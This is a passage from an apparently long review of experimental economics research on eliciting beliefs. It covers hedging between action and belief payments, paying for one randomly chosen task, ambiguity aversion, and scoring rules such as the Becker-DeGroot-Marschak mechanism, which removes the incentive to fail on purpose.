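In the simpler treatments, players guessed X or Y without saying how sure they were. Twenty-six subjects were paid for both tasks, and 54 played under random payment. The two groups' choices hardly differed, although subjects paid for both tasks again described the hedge clearly in the questionnaire, and some again said they were responding to hedging by others.

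Blanco and colleagues think people still hedged when the guess was simpler, but that the hedging was harder to detect. On the ten-step scale, they could use the strongest guesses to tell deliberate hedgers from people who picked at random. With only two possible guesses, someone who chose X and guessed X for insurance looks the same as someone who picked X twice at random. Hedging may instead have been rarer in this version, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the choices alone.

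In a further treatment, the researchers kept the simple guess and still paid for both tasks, but also offered 28 subjects a "safe guess". Under standard utility functions, nobody should take it, because the hedge was still available and better. Many subjects took it anyway, and hedging virtually disappeared. Few of them described the hedge in the questionnaire, although its payoffs had not changed.

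Blanco and colleagues suggest that people stop looking for ways to avoid risk once they have found an easy one. This could also help explain the prisoner's dilemma results. In that game, a subject could reduce risk by defecting or by moving her guess towards the middle, and both were easier to work out than cooperating while making a pessimistic guess. However, an experimenter learns little about the belief of someone who makes the safe guess.

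### How much depends on the questionnaires

The choices alone provide only modest evidence of hedging. The prisoner's dilemma choices and the simple guesses barely differed between payment schemes, and the difference on the ten-step scale was at the edge of statistical significance. The questionnaires provide much stronger evidence. In one group, 15 of 40 subjects described the hedge, compared with 2 of 74 in the other, a difference that would almost never arise by chance (p < 0.001).

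That comparison shows that people can recognise a hedge when one exists. It is weaker evidence about how many use it, because subjects under random payment had no working hedge to describe. The 11 who both chose the hedge and explained it are more informative, though some may have picked X twice without much thought and noticed only later that this guaranteed at least 15 points. The questionnaire was also unstructured, and Blanco and colleagues decided for themselves which answers described hedging.

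The two kinds of evidence give different estimates of how common hedging was. If subjects picked these combinations for other reasons as often as they did under random payment, hedging accounts for the remaining 16% of subjects. If the questionnaires are accurate, 28% hedged deliberately. By either estimate, most subjects did not hedge, even though the game was designed to encourage it.

### Stakes and bets on dice

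Blanco and colleagues did not know what their subjects really believed, so they could only compare groups. Armantier and Treich asked about dice, which allowed them to compare each report with the true probability. They recruited 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in June 2009. The exchange rate let them offer rewards that were large by local standards.

Each subject considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, she chose one of 149 pairs of payments, with one payment if the event occurred and the other if it did not. The pairs came from a quadratic scoring rule, so each choice corresponded to a probability, though the instructions did not ask for one. Subjects could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, or about $9, for accuracy. At the end, the experimenters drew one of the 30 events and rolled the dice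 to determine everyone's pay.

Besides this control treatment, Armantier and Treich ran six others, with 41 to 48 subjects in each. In two of them, subjects received a bonus if the event occurred, 2,000 francs in one and 8,000 in the other. In another two, subjects had 2,000 francs and could bet any part of it on the event, at a return of two times the bet in one and four times in the other. The last two treatments changed the accuracy pay. One multiplied it by ten, and the other replaced it with a flat fee of 3,000 francs.

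They fitted a curve to the reports in each treatment. The table gives the values of those curves for the simplest events, such as a random number from 1 to 100 being 25 or lower. The crossing point is the probability at which reports were accurate on average. Subjects overstated the probability of events less likely than this and understated the probability of more likely ones.

| Treatment | Report for a 70% event | Report for a 90% event | Crossing point in theory | Measured crossing point |
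|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 65% | 84% | 50% | 48% |
| Bonus of 2,000 | 61% | 79% | 25% | 43% |
| Bonus of 8,000 | 57% | 74% | None | 39% |
| Bet returns double | 61% | 78% | 50% | 49% |
| Bet returns four times | 57% | 73% | 25% | 40% |
| Ten times the accuracy pay | 57% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Flat fee | 68% | 88% | No prediction | 50% |

A bonus lowered the probabilities subjects reported, and a larger bonus lowered them more, as the theory predicts for risk-averse people, but the effect was smaller than predicted. With the 2,000-franc bonus, which was half the top accuracy pay, any risk-averse person who maximises expected utility should report 25% for an event with a 25% chance. On the fitted curve, subjects reported about 32%. With the 8,000-franc bonus, they should have understated the probability of every event, but they still reported about 32% for a 25% event.

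For likely events, the size of the predicted effect depends on the utility function. A subject with logarithmic utility and no other money would report a 70% event as 62% without a bonus, 55% with the smaller bonus and 42% with the larger one. The fitted reports were 65%, 61% and 57%, so the bonuses had roughly half the effect this function implies, or less. Subjects with other money or less dislike of risk would respond less strongly to the bonuses, but these differences cannot explain the misplaced crossing points.

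The chance to bet also lowered reports of likely events, and the higher return lowered them more. In theory, anyone who bet only part of her money should have reported the bet's break-even probability, which was 50% for the lower return and 25% for the higher one. The fitted curves flattened around the crossing point but never became completely flat. Subjects also spread their bets more evenly across events than the theory predicts. On average, they bet some money on even the least likely events and kept some back on the most likely ones.

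Armantier and Treich also found that the more people bet on an event, the more biased their reports were, and they interpret this as evidence of hedging. Some of this relationship could arise without hedging, because people bet more on likely events, and shading alone pulls reports of a 90% event further from the truth than reports of a 60% event. The comparison with the control treatment is better evidence because it holds the true probability fixed. For simple events with a 90% chance, the higher-return bet clearly lowered reports (p < 0.001), while the effect of the lower-return bet was borderline (p = 0.052).

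The two accuracy-pay treatments are relevant to how much an experimenter should pay for a belief. Multiplying the pay by ten pushed reports strongly towards the middle, as the theory predicts when relative risk aversion rises with income. The top reward was then slightly larger than a typical graduate's starting monthly salary. For an event with a 70% probability, the tenfold pay distorted reports as much as the 8,000-franc bonus did.

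Subjects who received only a flat fee gave reports that were closer to the truth on average but noisier. On the ten simple events, they put neighbouring events in the wrong order an average of 1.7 times, compared with 1.1 times in the control treatment. Armantier and Treich conclude that an experimenter who can tolerate the noise may prefer not to pay for accuracy. But none of these subjects had a bonus or a bet, so the result doesn't show how people with something at stake report when they aren't paid for accuracy.

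Bias also depended on how hard the probability was to work out. A third of the events involved the sum of the two dice, and another third involved a coin toss that decided which of two dice events would count. The probabilities were the same as for the simple events, but reports were further from the truth, especially for the sums. Expected-utility theory does not predict this. Armantier and Treich suggest that people treat a probability they can't easily calculate as itself uncertain and avoid relying on it. Beliefs about another player are surely harder to estimate than the sum of two dice, so when reports in a game fall near the middle, hedging and risk aversion may not be the only causes.

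### Indirect evidence from earlier experiments

Before these experiments, researchers had mostly judged the problem from data collected for other purposes. According to Blanco and colleagues, both *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002) and the study of 14 games by Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker concluded from indirect evidence that hedging had not noticeably biased the stated beliefs.

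Armantier and Treich are less confident, and suggest that stakes and hedging may help explain why subjects in the study by Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker so often failed to choose the best action given their stated beliefs. The prisoner's dilemma experiment does not support this suggestion. When both tasks were paid, 27 of 30 first movers chose the risk-neutral best response to their own guess, compared with 23 of 30 under random payment. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction to the one hedging would produce. Hedging may still matter in other games, particularly where a subject predicts the behavior of the person whose choice determines her payoff.

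Nyarko and Schotter also paid relatively little for accuracy, as many experimenters do. A small payment gives a subject little reason to change her action, but in theory it need not make her report more truthful. She may not bother to distort her report to gain a few pence, though the absence of obvious hedging in such data does not establish this claim about attention.

### When people hedge

Comparing the two games used by Blanco and colleagues suggests that people hedge when the opportunity is easy to see and the incentive is strong, but both factors changed at once, so the comparison cannot show how much each matters. The Copenhagen players could insure almost their entire payoff and work out how from a few numbers, whereas the London players could insure very little of theirs and had to think about the connection between one partner and nine other people. The experiments also differed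 in city and guessing task.

Armantier and Treich provide better evidence on how the strength of the incentive affects hedging. They offered the same kind of bonus at either 2,000 or 8,000 francs, and the larger one distorted reports of likely events more. Their subjects could discover the hedge more easily than the Copenhagen players could. Each option on their list was already a pair of payments, one for each outcome, so they could offset the bonus by moving a little way along the list. Armantier and Treich warn, however, that their results may not carry over to ordinary laboratory experiments, which usually pay much less.

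The evidence that visibility matters comes mainly from what subjects wrote. Nobody in the prisoner's dilemma mentioned the hedge, while more than a third of the Copenhagen players described it when both tasks paid on the ten-step scale. A cleaner test would keep the payoffs fixed and only make the hedge easier to notice. The investment version of the prisoner's dilemma comes closest to this, and it produced no hedging, perhaps because the incentive was still weak.

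The safe-guess treatment provides the most direct evidence that an easier alternative matters, since it differed from the simple-guess treatment only in offering that option. An experimenter judging the risk of hedging therefore has to consider what else a cautious subject could do and which option the subject would notice first, as well as whether a hedge would pay. Blanco and colleagues recommend asking about the whole group of other players instead of the subject's own partner, which weakens the link between the two payments and probably makes the hedge harder to see.

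## Paying for one randomly chosen task

Before Blanco and colleagues used a random draw to decide which task would pay, experimenters already used such draws in studies where people choose between many pairs of lotteries. Blanco and colleagues compare their use of the method to prescribing an established drug for a different illness.

### Why the draw removes the hedge

Let a be the money a subject earns from her action and b the money she earns from her stated belief. Both depend on an event she cannot influence, such as another player's choice. If the experimenter pays for both, she maximises E[u(a + b)], where E is the average over the outcomes she thinks possible. How much she values an extra pound of b then depends on a, so she has to choose her action and stated belief together.

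If a fair draw picks one of them for payment, she maximises

½E[u(a)] + ½E[u(b)].

Her action affects only the first term and her report only the second, so she does best to treat each task as if it were the only one. This holds for a utility function of any shape. If she has other money w, the terms become u(w + a) and u(w + b), which are still separate.

In the coordination game, the player with square-root utility thinks the other player has a 65% chance of choosing A, and she hedges to secure £10 when both tasks pay. Suppose the experimenter instead pays for one task drawn at random and doubles the prize to £20. Choosing A and guessing A still gives her a 65% chance of £20, because the two answers are right or wrong together. Choosing A and guessing B makes exactly one answer right, and the experimenter draws that task half the time, so hedging now gives her a 50% chance of £20 instead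 of a certain £10. Anyone who wants the prize would prefer the 65% chance, however much she dislikes risk.

Random payment also makes reports informative again in the betting example, where the subject with logarithmic utility reported 0.50 for every belief from 0.50 to 0.70.

| Belief | Bet, both paid | Report, both paid | Bet, one paid at random | Report, one paid at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
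| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

She bets less under random payment because she can no longer count on the accuracy pay to offset a loss. She bets as much as she would if the experimenter had never asked for her belief.

In a game, the draw also changes what players expect of each other. If nobody gains by hedging, players have no reason to adjust their own choices in case others hedge.

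### What the draw leaves in place

The reports in the last column of the table are still below the true beliefs. Random payment separates the belief task from the action but does not change the belief task, so a risk-averse subject shades her report as she would if it were the only task.

An experimenter could deal with shading separately by paying for the reported belief with chances to win a fixed prize. This method fails on its own when the action also pays money. Under random payment, however, the subject earns nothing from the action if the belief task is drawn, so in theory the two methods together remove both hedging and shading.

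Paying for one randomly chosen task does not remove the incentive to hedge against stakes from outside the experiment. A subject who will receive a bonus if the event occurs, whichever task is drawn, still has as much reason to lower her reported probability of that event.

The draw also halves the incentive in each task, because each has a one-in-two chance of counting. Blanco and colleagues doubled the value of each point, which restores the average reward but raises the amount at stake in the task that is drawn. People whose relative risk aversion rises with income would then shade their reports more, though doubling the stakes should matter much less than the tenfold increase in Burkina Faso.

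### The assumption of monotonicity

Random payment can be justified without assuming all of expected-utility theory. In *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) looked for the weakest assumption that would justify it and settled on one they call statewise monotonicity. The states are the possible results of the draw. Suppose a person prefers bet a to bet b, and bet c to bet d. Monotonicity requires that she also prefer a package that gives her a if the first task is drawn and c if the second is drawn to a package that gives her b if the first is drawn and d if the second is drawn.

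Such a person gets the best possible package by picking her favourite option in every task, so she has no reason to misreport. Azrieli and colleagues also prove that if an experimenter assumes only monotonicity, paying for one randomly chosen task is essentially the only scheme that makes honest reporting optimal. Paying for both tasks fails because the risk-averse player in the coordination game satisfies monotonicity and still hedges.

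They justify paying for every task under a different assumption, which they call "no complementarities at the top". It requires that a person's favourite options from the separate tasks together make up her favourite combination. Hedgers violate this assumption. The player who expects A would name A in either task alone, but the combination she likes best contains one A and one B.

Monotonicity allows people to depart from expected utility within a task. For instance, they may give too much weight to small probabilities, as long as they value each task's bet first and consider the draw afterwards. But they may have a reason to misreport if they treat the draw and the tasks as one large gamble and judge it by a rule other than expected utility. In *Validated RIS*, Calford and Chakraborty (2025) trace this concern to theoretical work from the 1980s, which found that several popular alternatives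 to expected utility give people a reason to misreport under random payment.

### Players who are unsure of the odds

Ambiguity aversion is one such alternative. An ambiguity-averse person prefers a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when she has no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. In a standard model by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, she considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by its worst expected result in that range.

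Suppose a player in the coordination game thinks the chance that the other player chooses A could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. A random draw decides whether she is paid for her choice or her guess, and the prize is the same for both. The table shows her chance of winning the prize.

| Own choice and guess | If the chance of A is 0.4 | If the chance of A is 0.8 | Guaranteed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
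| A and A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B and B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One A and one B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An expected-utility maximiser who used the midpoint of the range would choose A twice and have a 0.6 chance of winning. The ambiguity-averse player mixes her answers, because exactly one is then sure to be right and the experimenter's random draw is equally likely to select either for payment. Economists call this pseudo-hedging, because it looks like hedging but would gain an expected-utility maximiser nothing. It does protect the ambiguity-averse player against being wrong about the odds, since the draw gives her an even chance of winning whatever they are.

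She also violates monotonicity. In either task alone she prefers A, because naming A guarantees a chance of 0.4 and naming B only 0.2. Yet she prefers the package containing one B. This can happen only when her range for the chance of A includes one half. If the range were 0.55 to 0.8, naming A twice would guarantee 0.55, and she would not choose the pseudo-hedge.

Some of the Copenhagen subjects gave this reason in their own words. Blanco and colleagues found four such subjects among the 74 who played the ten-step version under random payment, and six more in their other treatments. These subjects seemed to understand the procedure well. One wrote, "I would rather have a 50% chance of winning either 14 or 16" than trust a hunch about the other player. In effect, they wanted to be sure that one of the tasks would pay if it was drawn.

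Blanco and colleagues did not measure ambiguity aversion separately, so they offer it only as a plausible explanation. Most of the hedge-like answers under random payment had simpler causes. Many subjects found the other player unpredictable and picked at random or on a feeling, and one explained, "I made my choice just because my initial is Y." The payoffs may also have contributed a little, because choosing X paid slightly more than choosing Y. A risk-neutral player who thought the chance of the other player choosing X was between 50% and about 53% would do best to choose X and also guess X.

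### How often people use the draw as insurance

*Randomize at Your Own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) tested whether random payment hides ambiguity aversion. More than 400 subjects were shown two bags, each holding two poker chips. One bag had one red and one blue chip, and the other could hold any mix of the two colours. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so anyone who chose the known bag accepted a prize 20 cents smaller to avoid the unknown odds.

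In the control group of 84, each subject picked a colour and then a bag, and that one choice determined her pay. Half chose the known bag. In the other groups, subjects chose a bag for a bet on red and a bag for a bet on blue, and a die roll determined which choice counted. A subject in these groups could avoid the ambiguity by choosing the unknown bag for both bets. She would then win if the roll selected the bet that matched the chip's colour, so she had an even chance of €10.20 whatever the bag contained.

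Only 25% to 29% of subjects in these groups chose the known bag both times. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects considered each choice separately, while the other half acted as if they had combined the choices into one problem. Random choices would also have produced rates of 50% and 25%, but subjects did not choose all four combinations of bags equally often, as they would have if they had picked at random.

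Drawing the task first and keeping the result secret is meant to prevent this, but it made no clear difference when Baillon and colleagues tried it. They gave each subject a sealed envelope containing the question she would be paid for, so she could reason that one of her choices already counted and that she should make each as if it were the one. The share choosing the known bag both times was 29%, compared with 25% when the die was rolled last, a difference well within chance.

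Their follow-up study found a weaker effect. Paying for one randomly chosen task lowered measured ambiguity aversion by 11 percentage points (p = 0.093), which suggests that about a quarter of ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices. The pandemic ended data collection at 215 subjects, leaving group sizes well below the planned 80.

These rates are far higher than four people in 74, but the experiments measured different things. Baillon and colleagues counted everyone whose choices fitted the pattern, whether or not they could have explained it. Their subjects also earned 20 cents more by choosing the unknown bag, whereas a pseudo-hedger in a game usually gives up some chance of winning.

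Someone who treats each task in isolation will not hedge even when both tasks pay, so random payment is only needed for people who combine the tasks. Among them, it works for those who maximise expected utility but can fail for those who are averse to ambiguity. Random payment should therefore reduce hedge-like answers without eliminating them. They are especially likely to remain in one-off games where players have little to base a belief on.

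### Comparing random payment with other schemes

Payment schemes can affect choices even when there is no ambiguity about the odds. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt (2015), in *Paradoxes and mechanisms for choice under risk*, gave subjects the same decisions under different payment schemes and found large differences in how risk-averse they appeared. If subjects had treated each decision in isolation, the scheme should not have mattered. The earlier working-paper version reports two experiments with 710 subjects in all, the second of which crossed six payment schemes with five pairs of lotteries. The lotteries had stated odds, so ambiguity cannot explain the differences.

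Calford and Chakraborty ran a larger test online with 1,003 people. Each subject first answered 24 questions under random payment, then learned whether her bonus would depend on those answers or on one final question. The final question repeated an earlier one, but the researchers didn't tell subjects this. For about half of the subjects, the final question alone determined the bonus, so the researchers could compare answers to the same question when it had only a small chance of counting for payment and when it was certain to count.

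| Question | Measure | One of many, paid at random | Only question paid | No payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for certain, or an 80% chance of $7 | Took the safer option | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| The same choice inside a two-stage lottery | Took the safer option | 74% | 69% | 71% |
| A 25% chance of $5, or a 20% chance of $7 | Took the safer option | 54% | 75% | 45% |
| Which of two images has more black dots | Answered correctly | 61% | 84% | 49% |

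Random payment made no detectable difference to the first two questions and a large difference to the other two. The dots question is the easiest to interpret, because everybody prefers the $6 for a right answer to the $1 for a wrong one. One image had 47 black dots and the other 45, so subjects had to count them to find the answer. They spent a median of 20 seconds on this question when it was one of many and 57 seconds when it was the only one that paid. With 24 questions and an even chance that the first part would count, each question had a 1-in-48 chance of being paid, so a right answer was worth about 10 cents more than a wrong one on average.

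Stating a belief about another player takes effort, so a subject may give it less thought when it is unlikely to determine the payment. With one action and one belief, each has a one-in-two chance of being chosen, and the loss of effort is probably small, but it could be serious in longer experiments. The study by Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker had 14 games. If subjects stated an action and a belief in each game and were paid for only one answer, every answer would have a 1-in-28 chance of being chosen.

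Random payment can also distort the relationship between two answers. Under expected utility, a person who takes the safe $5 in the first question in the table will also take the safer option in the third. With random payment, 59% of subjects made matching choices. The figure rose to 69% (p = 0.03) when Calford and Chakraborty combined answers to the first question with answers to the third from people for whom only the third question counted. This should concern anyone who uses random payment to measure how often people act on their beliefs, since that measure also depends on the relationship between two answers.

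Earlier evidence is divided. Calford and Chakraborty list six studies whose results are consistent with people answering honestly under random payment, five with evidence against this and two with mixed results, and they note that most had small samples. In one of the favourable studies, Colin Camerer had 80 subjects make 13 choices, then told them which one would be paid and let them change it, and only two did. This is reassuring, but people who see their earlier choice may stick to it to appear consistent.

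How choices are presented also seems to matter. According to Calford and Chakraborty, Alexander Brown and Paul Healy showed in 2018 that random payment is more likely to distort choices when subjects see those choices together in a list, probably because they treat the list as one decision. Putting the action and the belief on separate screens would be a simple precaution, but it may not be enough, because Calford and Chakraborty used separate questions and still found distortions.

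### Paying less for the belief, or nothing

Many experimenters instead keep the payment for the belief small compared with the payment for the action. Blanco and colleagues object that this may reduce hedging but cannot rule it out, and that a very small reward may not hold a subject's attention.

Paying much less for the guess than for the action can even increase misreporting in the coordination game. Suppose the right action pays £10 and the right guess £1, both tasks count, and the player has square-root utility and no other money. She thinks the other player has an 80% chance of choosing A. If she chooses A and guesses A, her expected utility is 0.8 × √11, or about 2.65. If she chooses A and guesses B, it is 0.8 × √10 + 0.2 × √1, or about 2.73, so she misreports her guess. With equal payments she would hedge only if she put the chance of A below about 71%, but here she hedges whenever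 she puts it below about 87%. This is because an extra £1 adds much more to her utility when she would otherwise get nothing than when she has already won £10.

A player with £10 of other money is much less sensitive. Her threshold is about 57% with equal payments and 58% with the smaller guess payment. The smaller payment does discourage hedging through the action. With equal payments, choosing B and guessing A was as good a hedge as choosing A and guessing B, but now it would risk the £10 prize to insure a £1 prize. Hedging therefore distorts the stated belief instead, which an experimenter might accept if she cares mostly about actions, but she gains little if she wants to compare actions with beliefs.

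Not paying for the belief removes the hedge completely, but the usual objection is that people answer carelessly when they aren't paid. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paid elicitation outperformed unpaid elicitation, and Blanco and colleagues cite evidence that payment reduces noise. More recently, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared simple unpaid questions with two standard payment methods online. A summary on a research blog, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, reports that the theoretical advantages of paying did not always produce better data.

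Not paying probably does more harm when the belief is harder to form. In the dots task, which takes effort, subjects who knew that nothing depended on their answer did no better than chance. Not paying should matter less when subjects already have the answer in mind, as they might after deciding how to play.

### Telling subjects that hedging cannot help

Experimenters can also combine random payment with a clear explanation. Blanco and colleagues did this with the 48 Copenhagen subjects who read the extra paragraph, with its explanation of why hedging would not work and its instruction to treat each task as if it were their only one. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that subjects might then avoid hedging simply because the experimenter seems to disapprove of it, but point out that an experimenter who wants honest beliefs would welcome that.

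The explanatory paragraph had no visible effect on choices. Of the subjects who read it, 8 of 48 (17%) chose one of the strongest hedge-like combinations, compared with 4 of 26 (15%) who played under random payment without it. Two of the 26 described a hedging opportunity in the questionnaire and none of the 48 did, but numbers this small could easily differ by chance. Blanco and colleagues conclude that most people who gave hedge-like answers under random payment did not mistakenly believe that hedging would work. The explanation would not help someone who was choosing at random. It would not persuade an ambiguity-averse subject either, because she wants a known chance of winning and the pseudo-hedge provides one.

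Explaining the scoring rule in detail can do harm. Danz and colleagues told students the chance that a red urn had been selected, such as 8 in 10, and then asked how likely it was that the urn was red, so the correct answer was known. More accurate answers earned a better chance of winning $8 under the binarized scoring rule, and everyone read that an honest answer gave the best chance. One group also saw the exact chance of winning for any answer they considered, both if the urn was red and if it was blue. The study paid for only a few randomly drawn answers, so it also tested reporting under random payment.

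| Information about the payments | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 42% | 53% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 33% | 40% |
| Only the advice that honesty pays best | 22% | 20% |

People seem tempted by the numbers to hedge within the belief task itself. If the true chance that the urn is red is 80%, an honest answer wins with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Answering 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. A subject may find it attractive to give up 5 points to gain 15, but the urn is blue only one time in five, so her overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. One student reported answering mostly 50–50 after noticing that this won the prize "75 percent of the time regardless of which urn was selected."

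The calculator worked out the overall chance of winning for any true belief and any report. It reduced false reports, but by less than leaving the numbers out did. In another treatment, students began without the numbers and learned them gradually from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* later reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre, but it did not test new subjects.

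An experimenter who withholds the numbers asks subjects to take the advice on trust, and most seem willing. Danz and colleagues offered to show the students in that group the exact rule after the session, and only one of the 60 asked to see it.

The choice of explanation can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund on why more men than women choose to enter a competition. When subjects received only the advice, men were more overconfident than women, and this difference helped explain who entered, as in the original study. When subjects also saw the numbers, their reports moved towards the centre, the difference in confidence disappeared, and confidence no longer helped explain who entered.

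## When the question is about the subject's own choice

Random payment removes hedging when the subject cannot influence the event. But experimenters often ask about events she can influence. After a quiz, for instance, they ask how likely it is that her answer is right or that she beat the other participants. She can then earn more for accuracy by changing what she does, even if she doesn't mind risk.

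### Failing on purpose

Suppose a correct answer to a multiple-choice question pays 1. The subject also reports the probability that her answer is right, and the experimenter pays her b times the quadratic score of that report. If her best answer has probability p of being right, giving it and reporting p earns her on average

p + b(1 − p + p²).

The bracket is the expected quadratic score of an honest report. Now suppose she knows that one of the other options is wrong. If she chooses that option and reports a probability of zero, she earns nothing for the answer but gets a perfect score for the forecast, which pays b. Failing on purpose therefore pays better when b > p + b(1 − p + p²), which simplifies to

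b > 1/(1 − p).

With p = 0.4, the threshold is about 1.67. At b = 2, a subject who does her best earns 1.92 on average, and one who fails on purpose earns 2.00. The second subject's forecast is correct, but the experimenter does not learn how sure she was of her best answer, and her quiz result no longer measures what she knows.

The threshold is 2.5 for p = 0.6 and 10 for p = 0.9, so the least confident subjects have the most to gain. If some of them failed on purpose, the experimenter would underestimate how much they know. She would also overestimate how well they judge their own knowledge, because those who did would correctly predict their own wrong answers.

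Paying for either the answer or the forecast, chosen at random with equal probability, does not remove the incentive to fail. The average payment falls to 0.96 for trying and 1.00 for failing, so failing is still better. Paying in lottery tickets does not help either, because the calculation does not assume risk aversion. Failing is better only when b exceeds 1/(1 − p), which is above 1 for any positive p, so a subject never gains by failing if a perfect forecast pays no more than a correct answer. Training rewards that combine correctness and calibration involve the same trade-off.

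### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism

An experimenter can also remove the incentive to fail by using a different payment rule. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak devised a method in 1964 for finding out what a gamble is worth to a person, and experimenters later adapted it to probabilities. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, describe how it works for a quiz question:

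1. The subject gives her answer and reports a probability r that it is right.
2. The experimenter draws a number z at random between 0 and 1.
3. If z is no higher than r, the subject wins a prize if her answer is right.
4. If z is higher than r, she wins the same prize with probability z, whether or not her answer is right.

Healy presents the method as a list of 100 choices. In each row, the subject chooses between winning the prize if her answer is right and a stated chance of winning it, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The subject's report marks the row where she switches to the stated chance, and the experimenter pays for one row drawn at random. A subject who believes she has a 40% chance of being right but reports 60% keeps the bet on her answer in rows 41 to 60, where the stated chance is better. According to Healy, honest reporting is best for anyone who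 satisfies the monotonicity assumption behind random payment.

If the prize is worth 1, her expected winnings are

rp + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2.

An honest report makes the last term zero and leaves (1 + p²)/2, which rises with p. Choosing an answer that is more likely to be right can only help her, because it improves one of the two options in every row and leaves the other unchanged. She therefore has no reason to fail on purpose, however large the prize. For example, she can expect 0.58 from the mechanism when p = 0.4, but only 0.50 if her answer is certain to be wrong.

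Under the quadratic rule, by contrast, the expected score of an honest report falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.75 at p = 0.5, then rises back to 1 at p = 1, so certain failure scores as well as certain success. Healy shows that the mechanism's payoff equals half the quadratic score plus half a prize for the event. The prize term gives the subject enough incentive to be right that it offsets any gain from failing predictably.

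The difference also matters when the experimenter asks for a forecast before the subject acts. Once she has reported q under the quadratic rule, a right answer changes her total pay by 1 + b(2q − 1). With b = 2 this is negative for any q below 0.25, so a subject who honestly forecast a one-in-five chance of answering correctly would earn more by failing on purpose. Under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, a right answer raises her chance of the prize by r, so failing never helps. Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary elicitation of beliefs in dynamic problems*, list questions about future behaviour among those that can distort what people do, and extend their analysis to decisions that unfold over time.

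### Which questions an experimenter can safely reward

The mechanism does not work for every question. In Pęski and Stewart's model, the subject chooses an action a, and her payoff u(a; θ) depends on an unknown state θ, such as the answer key to a quiz. She then reports her expectation of some quantity X(a; θ). If X is 1 when her answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, this expectation is the probability she assigns to being right. They assume that the experimenter randomly selects either the action or the report for payment, and pays for the report with a chance of winning a fixed prize.

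They call a question incentivizable if some payment scheme meets two conditions for every belief the subject might hold:

- Her only best report is the honest one.
- Her best actions are the same as they would be if the experimenter paid for the task alone.

An experimenter using such a scheme can truthfully tell subjects that they will earn the most, on average, by doing their best in the task and then reporting honestly. If the question is not incentivizable, that advice is false for some subjects under any scheme.

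Pęski and Stewart prove that a question is incentivizable if it is aligned with the task's payoff, meaning that

X(a; θ) = γ(a)[u(a; θ) + d(θ)] + κ(a), with γ(a) ≠ 0.

The term d(θ) can depend on the state but not on the action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The terms γ(a) and κ(a) only change the scale of the report, as in a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the experimenter can reverse them. After this conversion, the subject maximises her winnings from the mechanism by choosing the action with the highest expected payoff, as she would have done anyway. Questions whose content doesn't depend on the action are also incentivizable.

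The table lists their results for some common questions.

| Task | Question | Incentivizable? |
|---|---|---|
| Any | What payoff do you expect? | Yes |
| Any | How much less do you expect to earn than the best choice would have paid? | Yes |
| One multiple-choice item | How likely is it that your answer is right? | Yes |
| One item that also rewards near misses | How likely is it that your answer is exactly right? | No |
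| Guessing a number, with a penalty for squared error | How likely is it that your guess is within a given distance? | No |
| Test with several items | What score do you expect? | Yes |
| Test with several items | How much do you expect to improve from the first half to the second? | Yes |
| Test with several items | How likely is it that your score reaches a given cutoff? | No |

The chance of being right is incentivizable for an ordinary multiple-choice item because it equals the expected payoff divided by the prize. This stops being true when near misses also pay. Suppose the possible answers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, an exact answer pays 1 and an answer one step away pays 0.5. A subject gives the answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.35 and 0. Her best choice is 2, which pays 0.625 on average, compared with 0.525 for 1. But 1 is more likely to be exactly right, so it earns more under the mechanism,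 and she will switch to it if the prize for the forecast is worth more than about 2. A smaller prize would be enough to make somebody switch who was closer to indifferent between the two answers.

### Drawing the ties between actions

Pęski and Stewart therefore focus on ties between actions. They call two actions adjacent if those two, and no others, are best at some belief. A subject with such a belief loses nothing by switching between them, so even a tiny difference in what she expects to earn from her report would decide her action. A question is incentivizable only if the two actions still tie after the experimenter adds the payment for the report.

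They draw each action as a point and join the adjacent ones. Suppose the task is to guess a percentage, with a penalty equal to the squared error, and the subject can choose from five guesses. The drawing is then a line:

0 — 25 — 50 — 75 — 100

The guesses 25 and 75 are not adjacent, because anyone torn between them does better by guessing 50. In a multiple-choice question with four answers, any two answers can tie, so the drawing is a square with both diagonals.

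An experimenter can reward a question only if it is aligned with the payoff for each joined pair of actions. If the drawing has no loops, this condition is sufficient. Loops add restrictions, because the conditions for the pairs must also be consistent around each loop. When every action is adjacent to every other, as in the multiple-choice case, the experimenter can reward only questions aligned with the payoff across all actions. The proof of this last result requires at least four actions with sufficiently different payoffs.

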